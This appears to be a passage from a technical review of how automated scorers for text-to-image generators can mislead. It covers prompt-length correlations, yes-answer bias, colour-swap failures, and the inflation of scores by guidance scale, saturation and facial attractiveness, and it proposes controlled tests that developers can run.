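### Correlations with the wording of the prompt

In December 2024, Ross and colleagues published a study of the construct validity of CLIPScore, TIFA, DSG and VPEval, which turns the prompt into a short program that calls an object detector, a text reader and a question-answering model. They require a scorer to respond to both the prompt and the image and to avoid known shortcuts. A new scorer should also beat simple baselines and add information that older scorers lack.

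Ross and colleagues mostly looked for correlations between the scores and properties of the prompts, rather than editing images. They used captions from COCO, the matching photographs, and 11,525 images from each of four generators. The ranges below cover all five sources of images.

| Property of the prompt | CLIPScore | TIFA | VPEval | DSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | −0.10 to 0.50 | −0.74 to −0.45 | −0.86 to −0.69 | −0.94 to −0.74 |
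| Grammatical complexity | −0.01 to 0.23 | −0.39 to −0.34 | −0.51 to −0.41 | −0.48 to −0.41 |
| Concreteness of the words | 0.02 to 0.08 | −0.05 to −0.02 | 0.00 to 0.10 | −0.05 to −0.01 |
| Imageability of the words | −0.06 to 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.06 |

Concreteness is how easily the senses can experience what a word names, and imageability is how easily the word brings a picture to mind. Ross and colleagues treat both as visual properties and conclude from the table that the scorers rely much more on the text than on the image.

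That conclusion doesn't follow, because concreteness and imageability are ratings of the prompt's words and stay the same whether or not the image matches the prompt. A scorer that assessed every image perfectly could still show no correlation with either rating.

The strong and weak correlations also seem to come from different calculations. Ross and colleagues mark a correlation of 0.03 with concreteness as statistically significant but one of 0.29 with length as not significant. Both would be significant if calculated across all 11,525 images. The length figures therefore probably compare a few dozen averages, one for each prompt length. Averaging can greatly inflate a correlation. With 30 equally common lengths, a correlation of 0.1 across individual images would become about 0.9 across the averages.

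The same paper contains better evidence that the image matters. Each generator received the same prompts, so only the images can explain why the average TIFA score ranged from 64.7 for the weakest generator, GLIDE, to 85.3 for the strongest. Pairing each prompt with a randomly chosen image also sharply lowered every scorer's results.

Prompt length would matter if a developer compared scores from two different sets of prompts. When the base and fine-tuned models get the same prompts, any effect of length alone cancels out. Ross and colleagues point out that longer prompts may also score lower simply because they are harder for generators.

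### Questions whose answer is always yes

The study found stronger evidence of shortcuts. For the COCO captions, the right answer was "yes" to 99.7% of TIFA's yes-or-no questions and to all of DSG's. In TIFA's multiple-choice questions, the first option was right 94% of the time. A program that always answered "yes" or picked the first option would score about 97% on TIFA and 100% on DSG without receiving an image. Question-answering models are known to favor "yes" and the first option.

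A language model that answered the questions without the images came close to the usual scores. This shows that a TIFA score of 85 can't be read as "85% correct". Ross and colleagues take the result as a sign that the image may hardly be needed, but a model that doesn't see the images would give every generator the same score on the same prompt, so it could never detect an improvement.

A bias toward answering "yes" can also make a real gain look smaller. Suppose the requested object is present in 70% of the base model's images and 80% of the fine-tuned model's. If the answering model says "yes" whenever the object is there, and half the time when it isn't, the scores are 85% and 90%, a measured gain of 5 points instead of 10.

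TIFA, VPEval and DSG correlated moderately to strongly with one another and only weakly with CLIPScore. Ross and colleagues suspect the three are largely redundant. But in their study, one language model wrote the questions for all three, and one model answered nearly all of them. Because the three methods were so similar, their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's scale.

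### Ranking images by their errors

A more direct test holds the prompt fixed and varies the image. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) introduces T2IScoreScore, a benchmark of 165 prompts, each with between 4 and 76 images sorted by their errors. For a prompt about a boy in a green shirt posing with fruit, one group of images lacks the fruit, another shows a blue shirt, and a third has both errors. The benchmark compares each single-error group with the correct images and with the images that have both errors. It doesn't compare the two single-error groups with each other, because people may disagree about which error is worse.

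The ordering score is the rank correlation between the number of errors and the scorer's ratings, signed so that 100 is perfect. The separation score measures how little the ratings of neighbouring groups overlap. It is the largest difference, across all possible cut-offs, between the shares of the two groups rated at or below the cut-off. For example, if one group has ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other has 0.75, 0.5 and 0.4, a cut-off of 0.6 has none of the first group and two thirds of the second below it, which gives a separation of 67%.

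| Scorer | Ordering, all images | Ordering, natural errors | Separation, all images | Separation, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 73.7 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 | 76.6 |
| VIEScore with LLaVA-1.5 | 37.8 | 33.2 | 51.8 | 50.7 |

"Natural errors" are mistakes that generators made when given the original prompt. Most of the other errors were produced deliberately, using a separate prompt written for each. VIEScore uses a rating from a multimodal judge. DSG with GPT-4V ordered images best overall, but on natural errors it scored less than 4 points higher than CLIPScore while needing roughly a million times as much computation.

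Saxon and colleagues conclude that scorers that take little compute are sufficient or even preferable for detecting objective errors. The separation scores only weakly support this, because the measure ignores which group has the higher ratings. If each group held one image, any scorer that rated the two differently would get 100%, even if it rated the wrong image higher. With three images per group, random ratings would average about 57%. The measure therefore favours CLIPScore, whose ratings almost never tie, over TIFA and DSG, which often give two images the same rating.

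The ordering score has a smaller bias in the other direction. Suppose four images have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors. Ratings of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 get a perfect correlation, but ratings of 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 get about 0.95, although they are just as correct. The ordering score therefore slightly understates how well CLIPScore orders images. The answering models are also old, so the comparison between CLIPScore and question-based scorers may have changed since. CLIPScore's respectable result on this benchmark is consistent with its near-chance result on Hu and colleagues' pairs, because missing objects and wrong attributes are much easier for CLIP than prompts that require reasoning.

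### Swapped colours

CLIP does much worse when the wrong caption contains the same words as the correct one. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, had it choose between a picture's correct caption, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle", and one with the colours swapped, "a blue square and an orange triangle". On three sets of computer-generated pictures, it chose correctly 56%, 51% and 50% of the time.

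CLIP's image and text vectors each record which colour belongs to which shape, but the comparison between the two vectors loses this information. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recover each object's colour from one vector at a time. The classifiers were right at least 95% of the time on image vectors and 99% on text vectors, even for combinations absent from their training.

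In an invented example, each vector has three numbers. The first represents the contents, the second represents which colour goes with which shape in images, and the third represents the same pairing in text.

| Vector | Original | After moving the third number to the second place |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (2, 1, 0) | Unchanged |
| Correct caption | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Swapped caption | (2, 0, −1) | (2, −1, 0) |
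| Cosine with the correct caption | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Cosine with the swapped caption | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The two captions originally tie because the image and text vectors encode the pairing in different places. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear transformation of the text vectors to do something similar, and it substantially improved CLIP's matching without retraining CLIP. Standard CLIPScore has no such correction, so it would probably barely rise if fine-tuning stopped a generator from swapping colours.

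Winoground tests word order with two photographs and two captions made of the same words. In 2025, *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* reported that, in its tests, CLIP picked the right image for both captions only 11% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A scorer can fall that far below chance only by often giving the same image the higher score for both captions. SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, picked correctly for both captions 13% to 17% of the time.

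### Detail that the prompt didn't ask for

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that preference models mark down detailed images. Their reasoning starts from an approximation of the CLIP score:

CLIP score ≈ shared information ÷ √(information in the text × information in the image)

If the text and the shared part each contain 4 units and the image contains 9, the result is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. If adding detail that the text doesn't mention brings the image to 16 units, the result falls to 4 ÷ 8, or 0.50. Ba and colleagues expect PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward to have the same problem because they are built on CLIP and BLIP models.

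In the test, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo generated images from the original prompts and from versions that a language model had enriched. Both sets of images were then scored against the original prompts.

| Scorer | Original prompts | Enriched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPS | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 |

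CLIP's score falls by more than many of the gains that developers report. The preference models' scores fall very little. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, ImageReward's fall corresponds to a predicted 49% chance that a person prefers the detailed image, and PickScore's to slightly more than 49%.

In a second test, Ba and colleagues compared detailed images with the images that Pick-a-Pic users had preferred. PickScore rated the detailed image higher 75% of the time and HPSv2 72% of the time, so both favored detail rather than penalizing it. The figure was 58% for ImageReward and 53% for CLIP. This test is less controlled, because stronger generators made the detailed images, so the preference models may have rewarded better drawing. Ba and colleagues also labelled the detailed image in each pair as the better one because it came from an enriched prompt, without asking people which they preferred.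 Someone who asks for a simple logo may not want an intricate background.

The evidence therefore supports a penalty for detail in CLIP, but gives little support for one in the preference models. Ross and colleagues found that on each of their four scorers, at least one generator outscored the real photographs that the captions described, perhaps because photographs contain more than their captions mention. This result is compatible with a penalty for detail.

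### Which attributes people and judges weigh

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images on seven scales: aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, presence of the requested objects, style and overall quality. They then gave the same task to multimodal judges.

People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, and the correlation with aesthetics was among the strongest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings, by contrast, correlated closely with object presence. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes were almost unrelated to one another, yet its overall ratings correlated with people's at 0.46, close to PickScore's 0.50. Judges can therefore give similar overall ratings while weighing the attributes differently.

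These correlations don't prove that people weigh the attributes this way. A rater who likes an image may score it higher on every scale, as the schoolchildren in Campbell and Fiske's data seem to have done when rating courtesy and honesty. Object presence may also have mattered little because both images usually contained the objects.

Parthasarathy and colleagues then tested single attributes in cases where they knew the right answer. For anatomy, they posed a 3D model of the human body with either normal or impossible joint angles. For position, they placed household objects beside, above or below each other.

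| Test | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best specially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 78.2% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Position | 99% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 91.2% |
| Style | 79% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.8% |

Training largely closed the gap on position and style but not on anatomy. The judges often labelled energetic poses, such as running or kicking a ball, as impossible. Asking them to estimate the joint angles first didn't help. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that learned reward models have a similar weakness with distorted objects.

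### What newer judges have fixed

Word order is much less of a problem than it was. To succeed on Su and colleagues' caption tests, HPSv3 had to distinguish between statements about where objects were. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports that the previous best result on Winoground's strictest score was GPT-4V's 58.75, against an estimated 85.5 for people. In that paper, GPT-4.1 passes the human figure by choosing the best overall pairing of the two images with the two captions. This is easier, since guessing succeeds half the time, and an evaluator with a single prompt can't use the method.

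The bias toward "yes" now distorts scores less because VQAScore and Soft-TIFA use probabilities, so an image can lose points even when "yes" is still the likeliest reply. But the answer keys are still one-sided. *SVGFaith* (2026), on vector graphics, phrases every question so that "yes" means the image is right, even when the prompt forbids something. *FineGRAIN* (2025) finds that VQAScores are generally high and do not reliably identify the tasks on which generators often fail.

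The best judges still miss many visible errors. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) started from 750 prompts, generated a good image for each, and edited one error into it, such as a blue ball instead of a red one or a shadow pointing toward the light. Human annotators checked the edits and set aside those that didn't make the image worse. The ranges below cover Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B.

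| How the judge rated the images | Real errors missed | Harmless edits treated as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, plain instructions | 46–55% | 55–68% |
| One at a time, on listed criteria | 33–47% | 43–60% |
| Side by side, plain instructions | 32–36% | 20–35% |
| Side by side, on listed criteria | 18–26% | 11–19% |

Side-by-side comparison on listed criteria catches the most errors, but it also makes judges react to more than 80% of harmless edits. This makes win rates risky, because the judge could count harmless changes in appearance as wins. Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest errors to catch. *SVG-Score* (2026) also found uneven sensitivity in the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, which responded to errors more than CLIP did, but only weakly to wrong positions and quantities in black-and-white drawings.

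### A test set to build

A developer can run a small version of these tests before relying on a scorer. For each of the first six rows below, the developer collects 50 prompts like those the generator will receive and edits an image that fits each one. Two people then confirm that each edit adds only the intended error.

| Change | Example | Pass criterion for one item |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an object | "A dog beside a bicycle", without the bicycle | The complete image scores higher |
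| Change the number | "Three pears", with a fourth added | The image with three scores higher |
| Swap two colours | A red cube and a blue sphere, and the reverse | Each of the two prompts scores its own image higher |
| Add errors one by one | A boy in a green shirt with fruit, then no fruit, then also a blue shirt | The score falls at both steps |
| Add something forbidden | "A street with no cars", with a car | The empty street scores higher |
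| Distort a body | A runner whose knee bends backwards | The undistorted runner scores higher |
| Add unrequested detail | "A cat on a chair", with a painting on the wall | Prompt consistency: as in the last row. Preference: the scorer picks the image most people pick |
| Make a harmless edit | The same image resized, or saved again | Numerical score: the average shift over all images is under a tenth of the claimed gain. Judge: the edited image wins 45–55% of 400 comparisons |

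The colour test follows a rule from *A Contrastive Compositional Benchmark for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which contains more than 11,000 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in word order. Both prompts in a pair must make sense, and their pictures must be visibly different. The rule excludes "a bridge builds an engineer", which makes no sense, and swaps of fuchsia and purple, which look too similar.

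For the rows with 50 items, 45 passes is a reasonable threshold. A scorer that is right 95% of the time would reach it in about 96% of tests, and one that is right 80% of the time would reach it in about 5%. A judge that compares images should pass an item only if it answers correctly in both orders. Harmless edits need no annotation, so 400 comparisons are easy to run, and an unbiased judge would pick the edited image in 45% to 55% of them about 95% of the time. Colour saturation needs a separate test because people may like the change.

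A scorer needs to pass only the rows that bear on the developer's claim. A claim about counting doesn't depend on anatomy, and a preference scorer may reasonably rate a beautiful image with four pears above a dull one with three. The developer should run each relevant row on images from both the base model and the fine-tuned model. If a scorer catches 48 of 50 errors in the base model's images but only 38 of 50 in the fine-tuned model's, some of the fine-tuned model's wins may come from errors the scorer missed.

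## Separating a real gain from stronger guidance and brighter colours

A higher guidance scale makes an image follow its prompt more closely, but it also makes the colours stronger. At very high settings, the image becomes oversaturated and visibly flawed. *Guidance Matters* (2026) argues that popular scorers keep giving higher scores as guidance increases, even after the image has begun to deteriorate. If so, a fine-tuned model could outscore its base model just by producing images like those the base model would produce at a higher guidance scale.

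### Scores at higher guidance scales

For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", HPSv2 scored SDXL's image 31.45 at a guidance scale of 5.5, 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20. By 20, the image was oversaturated. If HPSv2 was trained with scores on this scale, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 76% chance that a person would prefer the image at 20 to the one at 5.5.

The averages over 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts moved the same way as the scores for the single prompt. HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIPScore averages rose as the guidance scale increased from 5.5 to 20, while those from PickScore and the aesthetic predictor did not. SDXL's GenEval accuracy was 55.8% at a scale of 5.5 and 59.6% at 14.1, so a developer could report a gain of almost 4 percentage points without any training.

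Part of the rise may reflect a real gain, because stronger guidance does improve prompt consistency. On OneIG-Bench, another automated benchmark, increasing SDXL's guidance scale from 5.5 to 10 raised the prompt-matching score from 0.564 to 0.594. The diversity score fell from 0.440 to 0.404, a loss that comparing single images would not reveal.

### Changing the saturation alone

Guidance changes an image's content and colours together. To isolate the effect of colour, *Guidance Matters* adjusted 20 real photographs from COCO to several saturation levels and scored each version. HPSv2 and ImageReward scores each rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the 20 photographs. If saturation did not affect the scores, at most one photograph would be expected to show such a rise.

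Fang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Too Vivid to Be Real?*, ran a similar test with the preference models PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 and MPS. All four consistently scored unnaturally vivid versions of real photographs higher. Fang and colleagues argue that such scorers lead developers to build generators that produce increasingly saturated images.

They also paired 5,000 photographs with images of the same scenes generated at a guidance scale of 7.5, and treated the photograph as having the more realistic colours. HPSv3 scored the photograph higher in 58.3% of pairs, PickScore in 48.5% and ImageReward in 42.7%. These scorers learned to predict preference rather than realism, so a low rate is a fault only if the user wants a realistic picture.

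The same paper contains evidence that the scorers tend to give unnaturally coloured images lower scores. Annotators' colour ratings of 6,690 generated images had rank correlations of 0.74 with HPSv3, 0.71 with PickScore and 0.63 with ImageReward. The scorers may therefore penalise bad colour when the differences are large, but still favour the more vivid of two similar images. The correlations could also reflect general image quality, since the annotators considered sharpness and lighting too.

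### People also like vivid colour

If people prefer brighter images, a preference scorer is right to reward them. *Guidance Matters* states that people often prefer "gorgeous colors" and cites a psychological study, *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images* (Lin, Mottaghi and Shams, 2023). In that study, 33 students rated 400 photographs from −100 (very unpleasant) to 100 (very pleasant), once in the original colours and once with the saturation halved. Pleasant photographs averaged 30.8 in the original colours and 29.0 at half saturation. Lin and colleagues didn't test colours stronger than the originals, so their result can't show that people like boosted colour.

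De Ridder (1996), in *Naturalness and Image Quality*, varied the colour saturation of photographs of natural scenes and found that quality ratings rose with saturation up to a point and then fell. People's favourite versions were more colourful than the ones they found most natural. De Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya (1995), in *Naturalness and image quality*, had found the same preference with ten raters and described it as small but systematic.

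People also react differently to more saturated colours. Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, showed psychology students and art students 16 paintings, in colours close to the original and with increased saturation. The increase had no major effect on how much the students liked the paintings, but it made the psychology students' other reactions more positive and left the art students more confused.

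A moderate increase in saturation can therefore be a real gain in human preference. The inverted U suggests that evaluators could find where a scorer goes wrong by showing people the same images at several levels of saturation and comparing the level they like best with the level that scores highest. If people's ratings peak at 20% above the original saturation and the scorer's peak at 60% above, increases between those two levels raise the score but make people like the images less. The best level will depend on the prompt, because a realistic photograph, for example, needs natural colour.

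### The effective guidance scale

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to classifier-free guidance (CFG), the ordinary form of guidance. These methods change how an existing network generates images, without retraining it, and the papers proposing them usually cite preference-model scores as evidence. *Guidance Matters* examines how much of each method's advantage comes from effectively increasing the guidance strength.

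In the formula for ordinary guidance, call the prediction without the prompt u and the one with it c. The prediction used is then u + w × (c − u), so changing w can only move it along the line through u and c. Another method uses some other prediction, m, which need not lie on that line. Its difference from u splits into a part parallel to c − u and a part at right angles to it:

m = u + w_e × (c − u) + remainder

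The number w_e is the effective guidance scale. Projecting m − u onto the guidance direction gives

w_e = (m − u) · (c − u) ÷ |c − u|²

where the dot stands for the dot product.

Real predictions have many thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Let u = (1, 1) and c = (2, 3), so the guidance direction is c − u = (1, 2), with a squared length of 1² + 2² = 5. Ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5 uses (1, 1) + 5.5 × (1, 2) = (6.5, 12). Suppose a new method uses m = (7, 18) instead. Then m − u = (6, 17), and

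w_e = (6 × 1 + 17 × 2) ÷ 5 = 40 ÷ 5 = 8

Ordinary guidance at a scale of 8 would use (1, 1) + 8 × (1, 2) = (9, 17). The remainder is (7, 18) − (9, 17) = (−2, 1), which is at right angles to (1, 2) because −2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 0. The developer of this method should compare it with ordinary guidance at 8, because the guidance setting can supply everything except the remainder.

Some methods alter the partly denoised image instead of the predicted noise. For these, *Guidance Matters* works backwards from two successive noisy images to the prediction that would have produced the change. It then averages the effective scale over all denoising steps, so a method that guides strongly early and weakly late gets the same number as one that does the reverse.

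### Eight methods against matched guidance

*Guidance Matters* compared eight methods with SDXL's ordinary guidance, first at a scale of 5.5 and then at each method's effective scale. The table gives HPSv2 win rates on 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts and 3,200 prompts from the Human Preference Dataset (HPD). The effective scales are for the Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Method | Effective scale | Pick-a-Pic, against 5.5 | Pick-a-Pic, matched | HPD, against 5.5 | HPD, matched |
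|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.5 | 90% | 74% | 91% | 72% |
| CFG++ | 8.9 | 82% | 68% | 83% | 66% |
| SAG | 8.1 | 75% | 59% | 80% | 64% |
| TDG | 8.3 | 62% | 48% | 67% | 47% |
| PAG | 6.0 | 61% | 48% | 68% | 65% |
| SEG | 6.1 | 60% | 56% | 70% | 66% |
| FreeU | 7.5 | 52% | 42% | 63% | 50% |
| APG | 15.1 | 20% | 20% | 18% | 19% |

The win rate of CFG++, which reformulates the guidance step, fell from 82% to 68% on the Pick-a-Pic prompts. Z-Sampling, which repeatedly adds noise back under weaker guidance and removes it again, kept a win rate of 74%. With only 100 prompts, these figures have margins of error of 9 or 10 points, so the HPD columns are more reliable. In those columns, matching the guidance roughly halved the margin by which CFG++'s win rate exceeded 50%.

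PAG and SEG lost only 3 to 5 points on the HPD prompts in the matched comparison, because their effective scales were already close to 5.5. The table therefore doesn't support the statement in the abstract of *Guidance Matters* that all eight methods suffer severely from this comparison. PAG and SEG steer away from a prediction made with deliberately degraded attention, and HPSv2 still rated their images higher about two thirds of the time. The main evidence against most of the methods is the average over five scorers. After matching, that average on the HPD prompts was 62% for Z-Sampling and between 41% and 53% for the others.

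*Guidance Matters* introduces a decoy, Transcendent Diffusion Guidance (TDG), to show how easily a useless method can look good. TDG replaces a random half of the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words) with blanks, makes an extra prediction from this weakened prompt, and steers away from it. A search then picked the settings with the best HPSv2 win rate. The formula also contains an ordinary guidance term, whose weight in the SDXL tests was 7.15 instead of 5.5. Against the default, TDG won 62% of the Pick-a-Pic prompts and 67% of the HPD prompts, but against matched guidance it won 48% and 47%.

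A bias towards saturated colour may also lead scorers to penalize a real improvement. APG is meant to prevent oversaturation at high guidance scales, but HPSv2 scored its images higher only about a fifth of the time, which *Guidance Matters* attributes to this bias. APG also shows that two methods with similar effective scales can produce very different colours, so methods matched on guidance scale can still differ in saturation.

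All of these comparisons use automated scorers. *Guidance Matters* reports no human ratings, so its claims that strong guidance damages the images and that TDG doesn't improve them rest on example pictures and the scores. Results also vary between generators. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Z-Sampling won only 40% of the Pick-a-Pic prompts against ordinary guidance at the default scale, before any matching.

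### Scorers that resist stronger guidance

The aesthetic predictor favoured stronger guidance the least. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, it scored CFG++ above ordinary guidance 39% of the time at the default scale and 53% at the matched scale, because it gave the more strongly guided images lower scores. But it doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can't measure the improvement in prompt consistency that is the main reason for using guidance.

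Matching barely changed CFG++'s PickScore win rate on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, from 56% to 57%. But on the 200 DrawBench prompts, matching lowered CFG++'s PickScore win rate from 52% to 42% and Z-Sampling's from 72% to 60%. PickScore also gave higher scores to oversaturated photographs in Fang and colleagues' test, so using it does not guard against a bias toward vivid colour.

Newer scorers have the same problem. When the guidance scale was matched, win rates under HPSv3 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts fell from 79% to 67% for Z-Sampling, from 66% to 56% for SAG and from 59% to 49% for TDG. UnifiedReward, a reward model built on a vision-language model, scored TDG 0.14 above the default scale but 0.03 below the matched scale.

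### From guidance methods to fine-tuning

*Guidance Matters* studies ways of generating images from an unchanged network, so it doesn't show that fine-tuned models' gains come from guidance. But fine-tuned models are evaluated with the same scorers, and their gains are often no larger than those from changing a generation setting. The table compares two changes to SDXL, with PickScore and CLIP scores multiplied by 100. The Diffusion-DPO figures come from the paper that introduced DMPO.

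| Scorer | Raising the guidance scale from 5.5 to 8.9 | Fine-tuning with Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | +0.14 | +0.53 |
| CLIP | +0.38 | +1.13 |
| ImageReward | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| Aesthetic predictor | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The two experiments used different sets of prompts and perhaps different versions of CLIP, so the sizes of the score changes are only roughly comparable. In both, though, three scores rise and the aesthetic score stays level. Diffusion-DPO could produce this pattern by strengthening guidance or by improving the drawing, and these scores are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

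Other fine-tuned models show a different pattern. Jiang and colleagues tested SPO, a preference method that trains scorers alongside the generator. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, the SPO version of SDXL beat the base model 96.0% of the time on HPSv3 but only 33.3% on CLIP score. Stronger guidance usually raises the CLIP score, so it probably doesn't explain this result, but brighter colours might.

Reinforcement learning can also build the effect of guidance into the network. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with guidance switched off throughout, and reports that GenEval accuracy rose from 24% to 98%. The base model started so low because it also ran without guidance. With guidance it scores 63%, so 39 of the 74 points were available without training. The remaining 35 points are far more than *Guidance Matters* could produce on GenEval by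 changing the guidance scale.

Zheng and colleagues used ImageReward as a held-out scorer for a second version of the model, trained on several rewards. The score rose from −0.58 to 1.49, but guidance alone raised the base model's score to 0.85, about 70% of the gain. They conclude that training can learn or replace what guidance does. Their main results table includes the base model with guidance, so readers can correct for its effect themselves, but only at one guidance setting.

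*CANDOR* (2026) goes further and compares a fine-tuned model, run only at guidance scale 7, with its base model at five scales from 4.5 to 13. The training uses no human labels and takes its reward from the generator's own denoising, so it could plausibly have acted like a larger guidance scale. For each scorer, the comparison uses the base model at the scale where it scored best on the test prompts.

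The fine-tuned model scored 0.704 for rendering text correctly, against the base model's best score of 0.644. It also beat the base model at every guidance scale on PickScore, HPSv2.1, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. On GenEval the two were about level, at 0.706 and 0.690. Guidance therefore can't explain the gains in text and preference scores. Saturation might still explain some of the preference gains, because there was no test of colour or human study.

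The base model's preference scores in *CANDOR* peaked at guidance scales between 4.5 and 9 and then declined, whereas SDXL's HPSv2 and ImageReward scores kept rising up to 20. A developer therefore has to find the best scale for their own model rather than take it from another paper. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) adds that some benchmarks, including the reasoning part of OneIG-Bench, seem to favour guidance. In *Guidance Matters*, SDXL's score on that part likewise rose from 0.193 to 0.223 between scales of 5.5 and 10.

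### Running the control

The developer in the invented example, whose fine-tuned model won 70% of 500 prompts, could test for both explanations as follows.

1. Generate images from the base model at five or more guidance scales, from below the default to well above it. If the highest score is at either end of the range, extend the range.
2. Do the same with the fine-tuned model. Its best setting may have moved, and *AR-GRPO* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to a different type of image generator, found that the best range varies even with the size of the model.
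3. Choose each model's best scale on half of the prompts, and compare the two models on the other half. Keep the seeds, number of steps and image size the same.
4. Measure the average saturation of both sets of images. Adjust the base model's images to match the fine-tuned model's average, and score them again. Then repeat the test the other way round, by adjusting the fine-tuned model's images.
5. Show people the unadjusted images from both models at the chosen scales.

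Splitting the prompts in step 3 matters because the highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by chance. If five scales are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score is about 1.2 standard errors too high on average. *CANDOR* chose the base model's scale on the test prompts, which favours the base model and makes the fine-tuned model's lead more convincing.

For step 4, suppose the base model's images have an average saturation of 0.40 and the fine-tuned model's 0.50. Multiplying the saturation of every pixel in the base model's images by 1.25 closes the gap, except where pixels reach the maximum. If the fine-tuned model's win rate then drops from 70% to 55%, most of its lead depended on colour. The adjustment is crude because it scales the saturation of skin and sky equally, so a scorer or a person may dislike the result for other reasons. Saturation can be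 corrected more selectively during generation. Fang and colleagues weakened the guidance only in regions with unnatural colours, which roughly halved the saturation gap between Stable Diffusion 3.5's images and real photographs, from 0.15 to 0.07, with no change in CLIPScore.

If changing the base model's guidance scale makes it do as well as the fine-tuned model, the developer can still claim that the fine-tuned model gives better results at the default setting, which has some value to users who never change it. But they can't claim that training taught the model to draw anything it couldn't draw before.

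The sweep can mislead when the scorer is biased. If the base model scores highest on HPSv2 at a guidance scale of 20, the fine-tuned model is compared with oversaturated images that HPSv2 scores too highly, and it could lose even though people would prefer it. Human reviewers should therefore look at a sample of images from each scale first, and the developer should exclude the scales at which the reviewers find the images spoiled.

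## When scorers reproduce people's biases about faces and beauty

An evaluator who checks a scorer against people's choices can't detect a bias those people share. If raters tend to pick the better-looking face, a scorer trained on their choices will also favour good-looking faces and will often agree with the raters. A fine-tuned model could then win most comparisons by making the people it draws more attractive, without drawing any better or following the prompt more closely.

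### Attractive faces among real photographs

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether raters have this bias. They asked 47 participants to each rank 20 sets of four face pictures and rate every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness. Half the pictures were real photographs from the celebrity dataset CelebA-HQ, but the researchers told participants that all of them were AI-generated.

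The main analysis used only the real photographs, which should differ little in technical quality. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the photograph they found more attractive. Some were told to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference", and both groups showed the bias (p = 0.0018 and p = 0.0006). It was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), so asking about fidelity seems to weaken the bias without removing it.

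These p-values show that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure how large the bias is. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have called a face attractive because they had just placed it first.

To see how far such choices could move a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues simulated one with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a competitor gains points for each win and loses them for each defeat. The site LMArena ranks image generators this way. The simulation set less attractive real photographs (average rating 34.1) against more attractive generated faces (67.9), and the participants' rankings decided each match. Over 10,000 runs, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on average. The Elo formula converts a gap into an expected win rate:

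expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

The generated faces' 124-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 67%. In the reverse selection, with more attractive photographs (63.5) against less attractive generated faces (53.7), the photographs led by only 12 points, or 52%. The smaller lead is unsurprising because the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness. Attractiveness therefore seems to have mattered much more than whether a picture was real.

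Mannering and colleagues selected these pairs to expose a vulnerability, so the 124 points are not an estimate of the distortion on any real leaderboard, where many prompts involve no faces.

### From raters to reward models

The same team then tested scorers for the bias. They took 100 CelebA-HQ photographs and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, such as paleness, age or attractiveness. This produced 16,000 images. Each scorer rated every image against the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows how the scores of five preference models correlated with the strength of the edits.

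| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness edits | Strongest correlate of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
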